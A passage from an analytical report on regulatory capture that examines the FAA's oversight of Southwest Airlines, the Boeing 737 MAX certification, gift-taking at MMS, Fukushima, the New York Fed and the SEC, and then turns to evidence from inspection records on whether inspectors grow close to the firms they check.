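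In *Actions Needed To Strengthen FAA’s Safety Oversight and Use of Partnership Programs*, Inspector General Scovel (2008) gave Congress a list of the 46 aircraft and the date each was inspected. Twelve were inspected after March 19. Several aircraft had passed repeatedly through airports where Southwest could have inspected them. Southwest officials said the supervisor had given them verbal permission to keep flying, and he later confirmed that he had known the disclosure was inaccurate.

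### Which step failed

| What the disclosure program required in 2007 | What happened |
|---|---|
| The airline stops the violation immediately | Southwest said it had stopped but kept flying the aircraft, and the supervisor knew |
| The airline proposes a fix for the root cause | Southwest counseled its staff and planned to add one employee, and the supervisor accepted this without recording any review of it |
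| The airline audits the fix | Southwest blamed "individual human error" and declared the fix effective, then reported five more missed directives |
| The FAA inspector accepts the disclosure and later closes it | The same supervisor did both, and nobody had to approve his decision |

The process first failed when the supervisor accepted the disclosure. The violation had not ended, so he should have rejected the disclosure and grounded the aircraft. Later steps could have exposed his mistake, but he controlled those too. The office manager did not know how serious the violation was because the program did not require him to review the report.

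The office also failed to check how many aircraft were involved. It did not obtain their tail numbers until November 2007, eight months after the disclosure, and without them it could not tell whether Southwest had reported every affected aircraft. In March 2008 the inspector general asked the airline to recheck its figures. Southwest then found another aircraft that had made 889 flights in violation of the same directive.

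Southwest found the original lapse itself and reported it within a day, as a voluntary program is meant to encourage. The FAA then had the information it needed to ground the aircraft but didn't use it. The airline also had little reason to fear discovery if it had stayed silent. FAA inspectors were supposed to examine its system for complying with directives every five years, but had last done so in 1999, and 21 key inspections were overdue when Southwest made its disclosure. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, self-reporting preserves deterrence only if silence remains risky, and silence had become fairly safe under this office's oversight. Southwest violated four directives a total of eight times between December 2006 and March 2008.

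### Warnings inside the FAA

In 2003, one of the two inspectors who later took the case to Congress raised concerns about Southwest's compliance with directives, but the supervisor blocked the fleet-wide review he wanted. In 2005, the office manager complained that the supervisor had let Southwest disclose a violation that an FAA inspector had already found, which the rules prohibited. A review confirmed one questionable disclosure but found no wider problem. A second review found five cases in which the supervisor's office had sent the airline a mild letter when it should have begun enforcement. Scovel found no evidence that the FAA acted on either review. In 2006, a third team blamed tension between the supervisor and his manager and recommended team-building exercises.

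In September 2006, an FAA inspector who had reported to the supervisor went to work for Southwest. Within two weeks he was the airline's liaison with his old office. He also managed the airline's compliance with directives and its self-disclosures. When Southwest disclosed the missed fuselage checks six months later, his former boss at the FAA decided whether to accept the report.

On March 22, 2007, one of the two complaining inspectors saw a mechanic at Chicago's Midway airport repairing a crack on an aircraft. He believed Southwest had disclosed the crack, and the aircraft had flown the day before. A colleague told him the supervisor had allowed it to fly. After the inspector began raising his concerns with management, the FAA received an anonymous complaint against him and removed him from oversight for five months while it investigated. Nobody substantiated the complaint. According to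 the office manager, the supervisor had said it came from a Southwest representative. One of the two inspectors also found insulting signs at his desk, and in February 2008 somebody delivered an implied death threat to his home.

By April 2007, the FAA's own reviewers had concluded that the supervisor had condoned the flights, but the agency moved him to another office and never completely relieved him of his duties. That autumn he admitted he had been wrong to let the aircraft fly, and said he had felt that "politically" a grounding would have "negative consequences for the FAA." The agency began enforcement against Southwest in November and proposed a $10.2 million fine in March 2008, after the case became public.

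The House transportation committee held its hearing on April 3, 2008. *Managing Risks in Civil Aviation* (Stimpson and McCabe, 2008), written by two members of a panel that later reviewed the FAA, recounts allegations that Southwest had flown at least 117 aircraft in violation of the rules with the FAA's complicity. That figure equals the 47 aircraft that Southwest first disclosed (later corrected to 46) plus 70 that had missed a rudder inspection. FAA executives admitted serious errors but said that they were confined to one office. The inspector general replied that the FAA could not know this, because its other offices lacked the same controls. In 2005, his office had found that inspectors at five large airlines had not completed 26 percent of their planned inspections.

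### Was the Southwest office captured?

The case easily meets the first two parts of Carpenter and Moss's test. The public had an interest in having these fuselages checked on time, and the supervisor let the airline's schedule override it. The third part requires evidence that Southwest deliberately brought this about. The airline hired an FAA inspector to deal with his former colleagues, told the FAA that it had stopped a violation when it had not, and may have been behind the complaint against an inspector who objected. But the investigations did not report that Southwest offered the supervisor a job or any other favor, and he gave the FAA's reputation as his reason. The record proves that he failed to enforce the rules and makes capture plausible, but it does not prove capture.

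The DOT Office of Inspector General also blamed a policy from FAA headquarters. In 2003 the FAA introduced a Customer Service Initiative to meet an international quality standard, ISO 9001, which requires organizations to satisfy their customers. The FAA defined its customers as the people and companies that requested certificates, other services or information from it. In practice these were airlines, repair stations and other businesses, not passengers. The inspector general thought the definition appeared to have had a "pervasively negative, although unintended, impact" on oversight, and he wanted the FAA to tell its inspectors in writing that they worked for the flying public.

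But he did not trace any decision at the Southwest office to the initiative, and the supervisor did not cite it in the statement Scovel quoted. Calling airlines customers may have made leniency easier to defend, but there is little evidence that it made anyone lenient. If it did, this would be an odd kind of cultural capture, because the FAA's own management would have taught its inspectors to see things from the airline's side.

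### The review team's defense of partnership

Soon after the hearing, the FAA faced the opposite criticism. It had ordered checks of compliance with directives at every airline, and on April 7 its inspectors found that 16 of 17 American Airlines MD-80 jets violated a wiring directive. American grounded its entire fleet of more than 350 MD-80s and canceled 3,100 flights in four days. Many people thought the FAA had overreacted to the embarrassment over Southwest.

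Transportation Secretary Mary Peters appointed a five-person Independent Review Team on May 1 and gave it four months. Its report, *Managing Risks in Civil Aviation* (Stimpson, Babbitt and colleagues, 2008), strongly defended voluntary disclosure. The team argued that accidents had become so rare that the FAA had to learn from the small failures that precede them, which usually only the people involved know about. It compared the FAA's disclosure program with those of nine other federal agencies and found the FAA's restrictions tighter than most. The team thought the rules were sound and that any problem was the FAA's failure to always follow them. It endorsed a change the FAA had made in May requiring the office manager as well as the inspector to sign off on each disclosure.

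The team took the danger of capture seriously, noting that most FAA airline inspectors work full time with a single airline for years, whereas inspectors at most agencies deal with many firms. It also thought that airlines have a stronger interest in safety than most regulated firms have in complying with regulations, because a crash is disastrous for business. That argument is persuasive for crashes but weaker for a single missed inspection, which probably won't cause a crash and is expensive to correct if aircraft have to be grounded.

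Stimpson's team disagreed with the inspector general over two remedies. He wanted the FAA to rotate supervisory inspectors between offices. The FAA objected to uprooting families and estimated that moving people every three years would cost $12 million a year for principal inspectors alone, or $129.3 million for all flight inspectors. The team added that rotation would lose inspectors' detailed knowledge of an airline. It proposed that outside managers review any office whose leadership had not changed for three years, with rotation only if the review found a reason for it. The inspector general also wanted an independent body to investigate safety concerns raised by FAA employees. The team thought the existing hotlines were sufficient, and doubted that an employee who distrusted all of them would trust another office within the FAA. The inspector general called the FAA's own alternative,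 a new internal reporting system, "unacceptable" because it left complaints with the part of the agency that had mishandled them before. The Southwest record supports him on this point, because repeated internal reviews had identified the problem and managers had not acted on them.

The team was less critical of the Customer Service Initiative than the inspector general was. It described the initiative as a way for airlines to appeal decisions they considered unfair, noted that most airlines had seldom or never used it, and concluded that the FAA should keep it but had named it badly.

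The team also offered a different account of the Southwest office. It thought the FAA had treated a conflict over how to regulate as a clash of personalities, and so had tried to get two managers to cooperate when it should have decided which of them was right. It found signs of the same conflict elsewhere. At one major airline, a single inspector was reportedly responsible for most enforcement actions. Airline officials and some FAA managers spoke of "rogue inspectors", and nearly everyone they described this way favored enforcement. Several of these inspectors struck the team as articulate and professional.

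The team therefore suggested looking for problems in offices where a few inspectors start most of the enforcement actions. This would have flagged an office as divided as the one overseeing Southwest, but it would miss one where every inspector had come to share the airline's view. Such an office might well seem harmonious, but the scheduled reviews of long-serving managers would be more likely to find it.

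The team met more than 400 FAA employees and the managers of nine airlines, but it acknowledged that it worked part-time, could not compel testimony and conducted no surveys. Its case for the programs rests mainly on the near-unanimous opinion of people who used them. A week after the report, Peters ordered the FAA to carry out all 13 of the team's recommendations, according to DOT's *U.S. Secretary of Transportation Mary E. Peters Announces New Steps to Improve* (2008).

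### What auditors found after the reforms

The next audit concerned the Aviation Safety Action Program and its three-party committees. In January 2006, a contract mechanic in El Paso died while two pilots ran an engine so that he could trace an oil leak. The pilots reported the accident to the program within 24 hours, and the committee accepted their report. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action* (2009), the FAA's member of the committee had once flown for the same airline. When another FAA inspector complained confidentially to a hotline about the decision, that member passed the complaint to the airline and the union.

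The pilots received warning letters, and FAA investigators recommended a $55,000 penalty against the airline. The committee had broken no rule, because the program did not exclude accidents. But the auditors argued that a confidential program gains nothing by accepting accidents, since investigators will look into them anyway. The FAA replied that pilots might be more candid with the committee. The union, as the third party, represented the pilots, and nobody on the committee represented the contract mechanic, so the union did not act as the check Ayres and Braithwaite hoped for.

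The audit also found disagreement about what the program was for. In the FAA's surveys of participants, half of respondents in 2005 said people saw it as an amnesty, as did 16 percent in 2006 and 25 percent in 2007. These surveys were very small, with 12 participants in 2006. Pilots at four airlines temporarily withdrew from the program in disputes over what could happen to someone who filed a report. Many considered even extra training a punishment.

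It was hard to tell what the reports achieved. One airline's employees filed 310 in a quarter, but the FAA's summary listed three safety improvements and did not describe the other reports. The government's auditors wanted to know whether other committees had accepted reports of accidents, but the FAA had no national data. The confidentiality rules that encourage employees to report also kept the auditors from seeing the airlines' files, so they could not check how the committees used their power to forgive.

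Five years later the auditors returned to the disclosure program that Southwest had used. For the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Further Actions Are Needed To Improve FAA’s Oversight of the Voluntary Disclosure* (2014), they visited ten airlines, interviewed 53 inspectors and drew a random sample of 110 disclosures from the 1,335 that those airlines had made since October 2007. The FAA now required the second signature, but the managers often had little to base it on:

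- In 77 of the 110 files, inspectors had recorded no details of any follow-up inspection.
- In 42, neither the inspector nor the airline had supplied enough information to show that the fix was in place and working.
- Inspectors at seven of the ten offices did not routinely read the airline's audit of its own fix, and three airlines had not carried out the audits at all.

Inspectors said they recorded their follow-up work in other databases, but the auditors could not match those entries to particular disclosures, so the missing paperwork does not prove that nobody checked. Two cases give clearer evidence of poor follow-up. One airline promised to upgrade its tracking system after missing a mandatory battery inspection, failed to complete the upgrade, and missed another inspection. Its FAA inspectors did not know the upgrade was unfinished, even after the airline disclosed the second missed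 inspection. Another FAA office closed a case in March 2009 although the airline did not plan to finish the fix until March 2011.

The 2014 audit also complicates the argument for rotating inspectors. At eight of the ten offices, inspectors relied on memory to spot repeat violations, but at four of them a principal inspector's post had turned over three times in three years. One new inspector accepted three disclosures of flights with too few flight attendants before realizing that the FAA had already accepted nine similar ones. Frequent turnover may have kept these inspectors from growing close to the airline, but it also made them easier to mislead. An agency that rotates its inspectors needs records that a newcomer can rely on, which the FAA lacked. The audit gives no sign that airlines had sought this lax oversight, and heavy workloads and a badly designed database could explain most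 of it.

In 2015 the FAA extended the cooperative approach beyond voluntary reports. Under what it now calls its Compliance Program, inspectors respond to most violations with counseling, training or changes to procedures, and reserve penalties mainly for operators who are unwilling or unable to comply. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that no office was in charge of the program across the FAA. It also found that the agency had not evaluated whether the program was achieving its goals, although three of the eight FAA offices that used it had begun their own assessments.

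### Southwest again

A hotline complaint in early 2018 led the DOT Office of Inspector General to look into Southwest again. That April, an engine failure on Southwest Flight 1380 killed a passenger. The office's report, *FAA Has Not Effectively Overseen Southwest Airlines’ Systems for Managing Safety Risks* (2020), cites both events as reasons for the audit.

One finding concerned 88 used aircraft that Southwest had bought from foreign airlines. AirlineRatings' *Audit finds poor FAA oversight of Southwest put passengers at risk* reports that the FAA's designees, people it authorizes to act on its behalf, should have spent three to four weeks checking each one. They approved 71 of them on the day Southwest submitted the paperwork, using summaries the airline had prepared. According to AviationPros' *'Diversion, Distraction and Power'* (2020), Southwest flew 17.2 million passengers on more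 than 150,000 flights in aircraft that did not meet safety standards. The law requires the FAA to ensure that airlines operate at the highest degree of safety, and the inspector general concluded that the agency could not give that assurance for Southwest. Claims Journal's *FAA’s Oversight of Southwest Airlines Slammed by Watchdog* (2020) quotes him as writing that the FAA was "not yet effectively navigating the balance" between collaborating with the industry and managing risk.

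The two Southwest cases had different causes. In 2007 a supervisor knew of a violation and allowed it to continue. In the used-aircraft case, the people responsible for checking relied on the airline's own account, which is closer to information capture. The FAA had also told its inspectors to oversee Southwest's system for managing risk without giving them guidance on how to judge the airline's risk assessments or safety culture. A cooling-off period or a second signature would have done little to fix the reliance on the airline's account or the lack of guidance.

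Southwest told Fox News that it "adamantly" disagreed with what it called unsubstantiated references to its safety culture. The FAA accepted the audit's findings and all of its recommendations. Whistleblowers later told the Office of Special Counsel, the federal agency that handles such complaints, that FAA officials had knowingly let Southwest act unsafely with few or no consequences. The FAA looked into these claims but could not confirm some of them, including an allegation that mechanics had been pressured to sign for unfinished work, because it could not obtain specific incidents to investigate.

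### Near misses on file before the Washington collision

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided as the jet approached Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of the FAA, reported in March that there had been ample warning. Its review of voluntary safety reports and FAA data on encounters between helicopters and airliners near the airport from 2011 to 2024 found that, at least once a month, an airliner's collision-avoidance system had issued an instruction to take evasive action because of a helicopter. The board also counted 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these, they were less than 1,500 feet apart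 horizontally and 200 feet vertically. In its final findings in January 2026, the board listed the FAA's failure to review its helicopter routes and the data available to it among the causes.

The FAA runs air traffic control itself and had drawn the helicopter route, so this case does not show an airline winning leniency from its inspector. It is better evidence about the benefit that is supposed to justify leniency, because the FAA received the warnings and did not move the route.

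Auditors had already described obstacles to using such data. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2013) found that the FAA did not let its inspectors and analysts use the confidential airline reports in its national safety database to oversee airlines. Recorded controller errors rose from 1,234 to 1,887 between fiscal years 2009 and 2010, but the DOT Office of Inspector General (2012) could not determine whether controllers had made more mistakes or reported more of them. The near misses in Washington were easier to interpret because they clustered around one airport and many had triggered automatic warnings.

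### Why falling deaths do not settle the question

Supporters of partnership can point to a strong safety record. Stimpson and colleagues report that deaths on US airlines fell from about 45 per 100 million passengers in the mid-1990s to about 2.5 in fiscal years 2003 to 2007. The passenger's death on Flight 1380 in 2018 was the first such death in the United States in more than nine years, according to AirlineGeeks' *DOT Says FAA Allowed Southwest To Endanger Passengers* (2020).

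As in the record that Reiss cites, the decline began long before the programs did. In the team's figures, the rate was above 1,300 just after the Second World War and about 440 by the late 1950s. The rate fell faster in the partnership years, by a factor of 18 in about a decade, compared with a factor of ten over the previous four decades. But better terrain warnings and flight simulators spread through the industry in the same period, and the 1990s figures include 1996, when three crashes each killed more than 100 people.

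Accidents are so rare that a single crash can also change the death rate substantially. At 750 million passengers a year, a rate of 2.5 deaths per 100 million passengers over five years means about 94 deaths. One more crash that killed 150 people would have raised the rate to 6.5.

Comparing airlines that joined the programs with airlines that did not would be more informative, but the two groups differ in other ways. An earlier GAO audit found that smaller airlines in particular stayed out because of equipment costs and fear of sanctions. Small airlines also fly different aircraft on different routes, so a difference in accident rates would be weak evidence of reporting's effect on safety.

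Low death rates do not rule out lax oversight by the FAA. Southwest's 46 overdue aircraft made 61,224 flights in violation of the directive, and five of them had cracks. Nobody died, so death counts alone would not have revealed the lapse at the FAA office that let them fly.

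## Investigations of aircraft certification, offshore drilling, nuclear power and banking

Nobody died because of Southwest's overdue inspections, but the best-known accusations of regulatory capture follow disasters. Two official inquiries, one into the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and one into the Fukushima nuclear accident, used the term. Carpenter and Moss's test requires that the industry intended to shift regulation away from the public interest and succeeded, so a close relationship and a bad outcome are not enough to show capture.

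### Boeing employees who acted for the FAA

The FAA must certify every new aircraft design, but it cannot check every part itself. Under its Organization Designation Authorization program, a manufacturer's employees do some of the checking on the FAA's behalf. At Boeing, the company pays these employees and decides their promotions. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the head of Boeing's unit for this work was also the vice president for safety and compliance in its commercial aircraft division.

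The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft had new flight-control software, called MCAS, that could push its nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on only one of the two sensors measuring the aircraft's angle to the airflow. In October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight, which crashed into the Java Sea. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way less than five months later. The two crashes killed 346 people.

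After an 18-month investigation of the Boeing 737 MAX that drew on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews, the House committee's Democratic staff concluded that the FAA's "grossly insufficient oversight" resulted from regulatory capture. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that the main factors the committee identified included production pressure, a "culture of concealment" and the conflicted position of the employees who represented the FAA inside Boeing. In a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, 39 percent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

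Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the certification had followed the rules, and the committee replied that two crashes of a compliant aircraft proved the system was flawed. That is a good argument for better rules but weaker evidence of regulatory capture, because an honest regulator can also approve a design that fails. A panel appointed by the transportation secretary had concluded in January 2020 that the FAA followed its established process, and it defended delegation.

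The evidence is better for one FAA decision. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived an FAA group about how MCAS worked. The group, which sets pilot training requirements, left MCAS out of its report, and pilots' manuals did not mention it. Boeing's deception therefore moved the FAA's decision away from the public interest. But the pilots presumably lied because they expected the group to demand more training if it knew the truth, so this part of the FAA was not simply doing what Boeing wanted. A single deception also does not meet a definition of capture that requires regulation to favor the industry consistently or repeatedly.

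The committee came closer to showing a pattern when it described FAA managers siding with Boeing against the agency's engineers, in one case over how well the MAX's rudder cables were protected from engine debris. If managers did this often, and did it because Boeing pressed them to, weak capture is a fair description. But a manager may also overrule an engineer because he finds the company's argument convincing, and an investigator would have to judge the engineering to know which reason applied.

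Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each employee a manufacturer picks to do delegated work, and supervisors who interfere with these employees face fines. In February 2024 an expert panel ordered by Congress found that Boeing had reorganized its unit, which reduced opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still punish these employees through pay and furlough ranking.

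### Gifts to offshore inspectors

Unlike Boeing's designees, who worked for the company they checked, inspectors at the Interior Department's Minerals Management Service (MMS) worked for the government, but many had come from the oil companies and had friends there. MMS leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the royalties, and inspected about 4,000 platforms in the Gulf of Mexico. On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and began a spill of about 4.9 million barrels of oil.

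Five weeks later, the Interior Department published its Office of Inspector General's report on the MMS office in Lake Charles, Louisiana, *Island Operating Company, et. al* (2010). Inspectors there had accepted meals, hunting and fishing trips, and entry to shooting contests from companies in the industry they oversaw. Two flew to a college football game in Atlanta on a private plane with an offshore contractor's manager. One of the two told an acquaintance at an oil company that he took gifts from "good friends that I wouldn't write up anyway," but later denied ever trading leniency for a gift. The district manager said many inspectors had been friends with industry staff since childhood.

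The investigators also reviewed the record of an inspector who had once worked for Island Operating Company, a contractor that ran platforms for their owners. Between October 2007 and May 2008 he inspected its platforms 47 times and recorded 16 violations. In June 2008 he began discussing a job with the company. He inspected four more of its platforms, recorded no violations, and resigned in August to work there. This is what Laffont and Tirole's theory would predict, but four inspections is a very small sample. Even if he had stayed as strict as before, finding about one violation for every three inspections, he would have had roughly a one-in-four chance of finding none in four inspections.

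A more serious allegation was that platform staff filled in the inspection forms in pencil and inspectors traced over the writing in ink. The investigators reviewed 556 files and found a small number that mixed pencil and ink, but they could not tell whether anyone had committed fraud.

The clearest sign that an official traded favors for gifts came from New Orleans. Don Howard, a regional supervisor, accepted about $6,678 in trips, meals and other gifts from Rowan, a drilling contractor. Then, apparently at Rowan's request, he improperly issued a letter directing the company to salvage a sunken rig. The letter seemed integral to Rowan's effort to collect $90 million in insurance, but the money at stake was the insurers' and the letter did not excuse a safety violation. Howard pleaded guilty to making a false statement, for failing to report gifts, rather than to bribery. MMS fired him in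 January 2007, and gift-taking at Lake Charles seems to have dropped sharply afterwards, so his dismissal may have done more to discourage it than years of annual ethics training.

The investigators did not connect any of this to the Deepwater Horizon. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *BP and Other Companies Exploited a Regulatory Agency* (2017), the national commission on the spill called "failure of industry management" its root cause. The publication nevertheless counts the industry's exploitation of a weak agency as a factor.

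### Conflicting duties and pressure to drill

Many commentators blamed the design of the Minerals Management Service (MMS). Honigsberg (2011), in *Conflict of Interest That Led to the Gulf Oil Disaster*, argues that combining revenue collection with oversight created a dangerous conflict of interest. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar gave the same reason when he announced his plan to split MMS into three parts a month after the Deepwater Horizon explosion.

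Carrigan (2012) argues in *Structured to Fail* that this conflict between revenue collection and regulation mattered much less than people supposed. The revenue staff were based in Colorado and the inspectors mainly near the Gulf, and the two groups had trouble even sharing production data. Congress spent years complaining about uncollected royalties and paid little attention to regulation. Carrigan suggests that if either job suffered because of the other, it was revenue collection. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011), he also pointed out that the worst misconduct, including sexual relationships with people in the industry, mostly involved the revenue unit.

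Carrigan takes a second conflict more seriously. The division that regulated drilling also leased the seabed for it, and its staff worked closely together. Having both duties does not by itself explain which one took priority. Carrigan argues that leasing did because politicians and the public wanted more drilling. In 1995 Congress waived royalties on many deepwater leases, and presidents of both parties later moved to open new areas. *Reform in Real Time* counts 22 congressional hearings between 1982 and 1995 at which MMS staff testified and offshore regulation was a substantial topic, but only one between 1996 and 2009. In Gallup polls, Americans preferred protecting the environment to economic growth by almost four to one in 1990, but by early 2010 growth led by 15 percentage points.

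Officials at the agency were also rewarded for leasing. According to *Why Agencies Fail*, an essay on a Middlebury College website, the regional director Chris Oynes won a presidential award in 1998 for leasing a record number of tracts, which brought in $824 million. He recalled that environmental groups never came to the agency's meetings. But Oynes also reported Howard's hunting trips to the inspector general, so an official could be keen on leasing without tolerating gifts.

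Carrigan makes a good case that royalties did not corrupt safety regulation. But the Lake Charles findings concern the safety inspectors themselves, and national demand for oil does not explain why an inspector would go easy on his friends. The polls are limited in a similar way, since Gallup did not ask voters whether inspectors should overlook violations. Some of the political pressure may also have come from the oil industry, which wanted more drilling. Such pressure would be capture of Congress in Stigler's sense, and the hearing counts cannot rule it out.

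The evidence shows improper favors, some signs of leniency, and strong political reasons for the regulator to be weak, but it does not show that the industry's favors caused the weakness. A co-chairman of the national commission was suitably cautious when he called MMS "certainly outgunned and possibly captured." The right remedy depends on what caused the weakness. Carrigan found that splitting the agency barely changed how its staff worked together, and the split could do nothing about friendships in Lake Charles.

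### Japan's nuclear regulator

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant, run by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and knocked out its power, and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament set up the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission, whose ten members held 900 hours of hearings and visited nuclear plants nine times, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*.

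The commission reported in July 2012 that the relationship between NISA and TEPCO amounted to regulatory capture. It found that both had known a tsunami could flood the plant's backup power supply and had done nothing (World Socialist Web Site, 2012). It also described how TEPCO resisted new safety rules through the power companies' federation because they would interfere with its operations and weaken its position in lawsuits. In the early 1990s, officials considering whether plants should prepare for a long loss of power asked the power companies to draft the reasons why this was unnecessary.

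This case comes closest of those here to passing the test. The public interest is obvious, the regulators repeatedly gave way to the companies, and the commission identified both what the companies did and why. Other inquiries broadly agreed that oversight had been weak, even though their sponsors distrusted one another.

The finding is complicated by the fact that TEPCO partly concealed the danger about which NISA was too lenient. In 2008 TEPCO calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 meters at the plant, but it did not give NISA that figure until four days before the accident. It is also unclear whether stricter regulation would have prevented the meltdowns. Banks's *The Fukushima accident* reports the commission's conclusion that the accident "could and should have been foreseen and prevented." Japan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the state was not liable, because the tsunami was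 so much larger than forecast that a seawall built to the forecast would probably not have stopped it. Both conclusions can be right, because waterproofed generators might have survived a wave that a seawall could not stop. A regulator can also be captured even if its capture did not cause the accident.

### Deference at the New York Fed

While TEPCO had to work for its influence, the deference at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises several of the largest American banks, seems to have come largely from inside. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to study how it had supervised banks before the financial crisis. Beim interviewed dozens of employees and promised to keep his results secret. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), he concluded that the greatest obstacle was the institution's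 own culture. Examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses, who pushed them toward a consensus that weakened their findings.

CU Times' *Fed to blame for 2008 financial crisis* (2014) quotes a footnote in which a supervisor told Beim's team of seeing capture set in "within three weeks on the job." Three weeks is too short a time to become friends with a bank's managers, so a newcomer who changes that quickly has more likely learned from colleagues how to behave. If so, moving examiners from bank to bank would not help much. Some interviewees gave a simpler explanation, that the staff who managed relations with the banks lacked seniority, training and confidence.

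The report became public, and in 2014 a former examiner, Carmen Segarra, released secret recordings of her supervisors. At a hearing published as the Senate Banking Committee's *Improving Financial Institution Supervision* (2015), Senator Joe Manchin said the supervisors had wanted her to soften her findings about a large bank. Senators also discussed an examiner who had left for Goldman Sachs and then received confidential information from a former colleague. The subcommittee's chairman, Sherrod Brown, complained that sometimes banks need not capture anyone because "the agencies handcuff themselves." That distinction matters for Carpenter and Moss's test, and Beim's evidence mostly describes agencies restraining themselves. The evidence comes from people with little reason to flatter their employer and is good evidence of deference, but it doesn't show that banks set out to produce that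 deference.

Dudley replied that the largest banks had more than doubled their core capital since 2009. This increase shows that the rules had become stricter, but an examiner can still defer to a bank under strict rules.

### Supervision that banks could leave

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had a different weakness because its program for supervising large investment banks was voluntary. It created the program in 2004, when no American regulator oversaw these banks as whole groups. According to SEC Actions' *The Collapse of Bear Stearns And The SEC's Requests For Additional Authority*, the program attracted banks because joining let them keep their European operations out of reach of European Union supervisors.

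Bear Stearns, one of the members, collapsed in March 2008. SEC staff had asked whether the firm was thinking of raising capital but had not pressed it to, according to Evening Spark (2008), a blog that quoted an unredacted copy of the SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008). The SEC closed the program that September. SEC chairman Christopher Cox said the preceding months had made it clear that "voluntary regulation does not work" (quoted in American Banker's *SEC Ends Bank Program After Bear Stearns Report*).

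Cox blamed the banks' freedom to leave, but banks that left would presumably have faced the European supervision they had joined to avoid. The SEC may therefore have had more bargaining power than it used. Banks under compulsory supervision also failed in 2008, as SEC staff pointed out in their reply to the audit. The banks in the program did obtain a valuable benefit from the SEC, which asked for little in return. It is harder to say whether they captured the SEC or the SEC merely misjudged the danger, because almost everyone misjudged it. Under the FAA's disclosure program, by contrast, an airline that stops disclosing still faces inspections and fines.

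### What inquiries after disasters miss

All these inquiries examined regulators that had already failed, so they cannot show how often closeness between regulators and firms leads to failure. Suppose 80 of 100 regulatory offices work closely with their firms and 20 keep their distance. If closeness has no effect and one office in 20 in each group has a disaster, investigators would examine five disasters and find a close relationship in four of them. They would probably blame the closeness, even though the other 76 close offices had no disaster. To learn whether closeness matters, they would need to compare the failure rates of the two groups, but offices without disasters do not prompt inquiries.

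Hindsight also changes how people judge the same conduct. MMS had worked with the oil industry on safety standards since 1991 and left some of them voluntary. Over the 35 years to 2009, offshore drilling in federal waters spilled about 121,000 barrels, compared with over 430,000 in the decade before that. Until April 2010, a defender could have cited those figures as proof that cooperation worked. The Deepwater Horizon then spilled about 40 times as much as in those 35 years, and critics cited the same cooperation as proof of capture. Carrigan cautions against both readings, because a low spill total can hide the risk of a rare and enormous accident.

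Critics sometimes call a regulator captured before they know what caused a failure. Within weeks of the explosion, Time's *The Minerals Management Service* conceded that it was too soon to know whether poor regulation had led to the spill, but had "no doubt" that the agency had been captured. Carpenter and Moss began their project partly in response to this habit of treating any regulatory failure as proof of capture.

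Evidence gathered before a disaster is less prone to this problem. The Lake Charles investigation began with an anonymous letter in October 2008, and the inspector general's staff dated their report March 31, 2010, three weeks before the rig exploded. The department hurried to publish the report because of the disaster, but the disaster could not have influenced the findings.

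## Enforcement records and the closeness of inspectors to firms

Unlike inquiries after disasters, enforcement records cover every firm an agency inspects. Researchers can use them to check whether the same restaurant, oil platform or bank gets a worse report when a different inspector arrives. In these records, inspectors may be close to a firm because they have visited the site before, answer to a local government, work from a nearby office, or hope for a job with the firms they oversee.

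### Three explanations for a better report

An inspector who records fewer violations on a return visit may have grown lenient or inattentive, or the firm may have fixed what he found last time. Knowledge of the site should have the opposite effect, because an inspector who knows a plant's weak points can find faults that a stranger would miss. These explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when an equally strict newcomer takes over:

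| What familiarity has done | What the newcomer finds | Effect of the change on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Made the old inspector lenient or inattentive | More violations | Safety improves |
| Taught him where the faults are | Fewer violations | Safety gets worse |
| Nothing, because the firm really improved | About the same number | No change |

The predictions hold only if the firm's condition doesn't determine who inspects it. An agency may send its strictest inspectors to the firms it distrusts, and in a simple comparison, violations caused by bad firms would then be attributed to strict inspectors. Random assignment would solve this, and some experiments with auditors have used it. Most of the studies below rely on the next best option, an outside factor such as an office closure, a fixed rotation schedule or bad weather.

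### Restaurants and factories

Jin and Lee (2018), in *A Tale of Repetition*, studied restaurant inspections in Florida. After adjusting for how strict each inspector was in general, they found that inspectors new to a restaurant reported 13 to 18 percent more violations than the previous inspectors had on their second visits.

Real improvement cannot easily explain this result, because a restaurant that had cleaned up would look clean to a new inspector too. But improvement could explain it if the restaurant had fixed only the things its old inspector looked for. Inspectors differ in what they care about, so a new one might then find more problems even if the old one had not been lenient.

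Jin and Lee think the likely reason is that inspectors pay more attention on a first visit. Other researchers have cited an earlier version of Jin and Lee's work as evidence of collusion between inspectors and restaurants. We can't tell from violation counts alone which explanation is right, but rotating inspectors would help in either case.

Private auditors show a similar pattern. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) studied nearly 17,000 audits that checked whether nearly 6,000 suppliers followed the codes of conduct set by global brands. Audit teams reported fewer violations if they had been to the supplier before. They also reported fewer if they were less experienced or less trained, if all their members were men, or if the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer.

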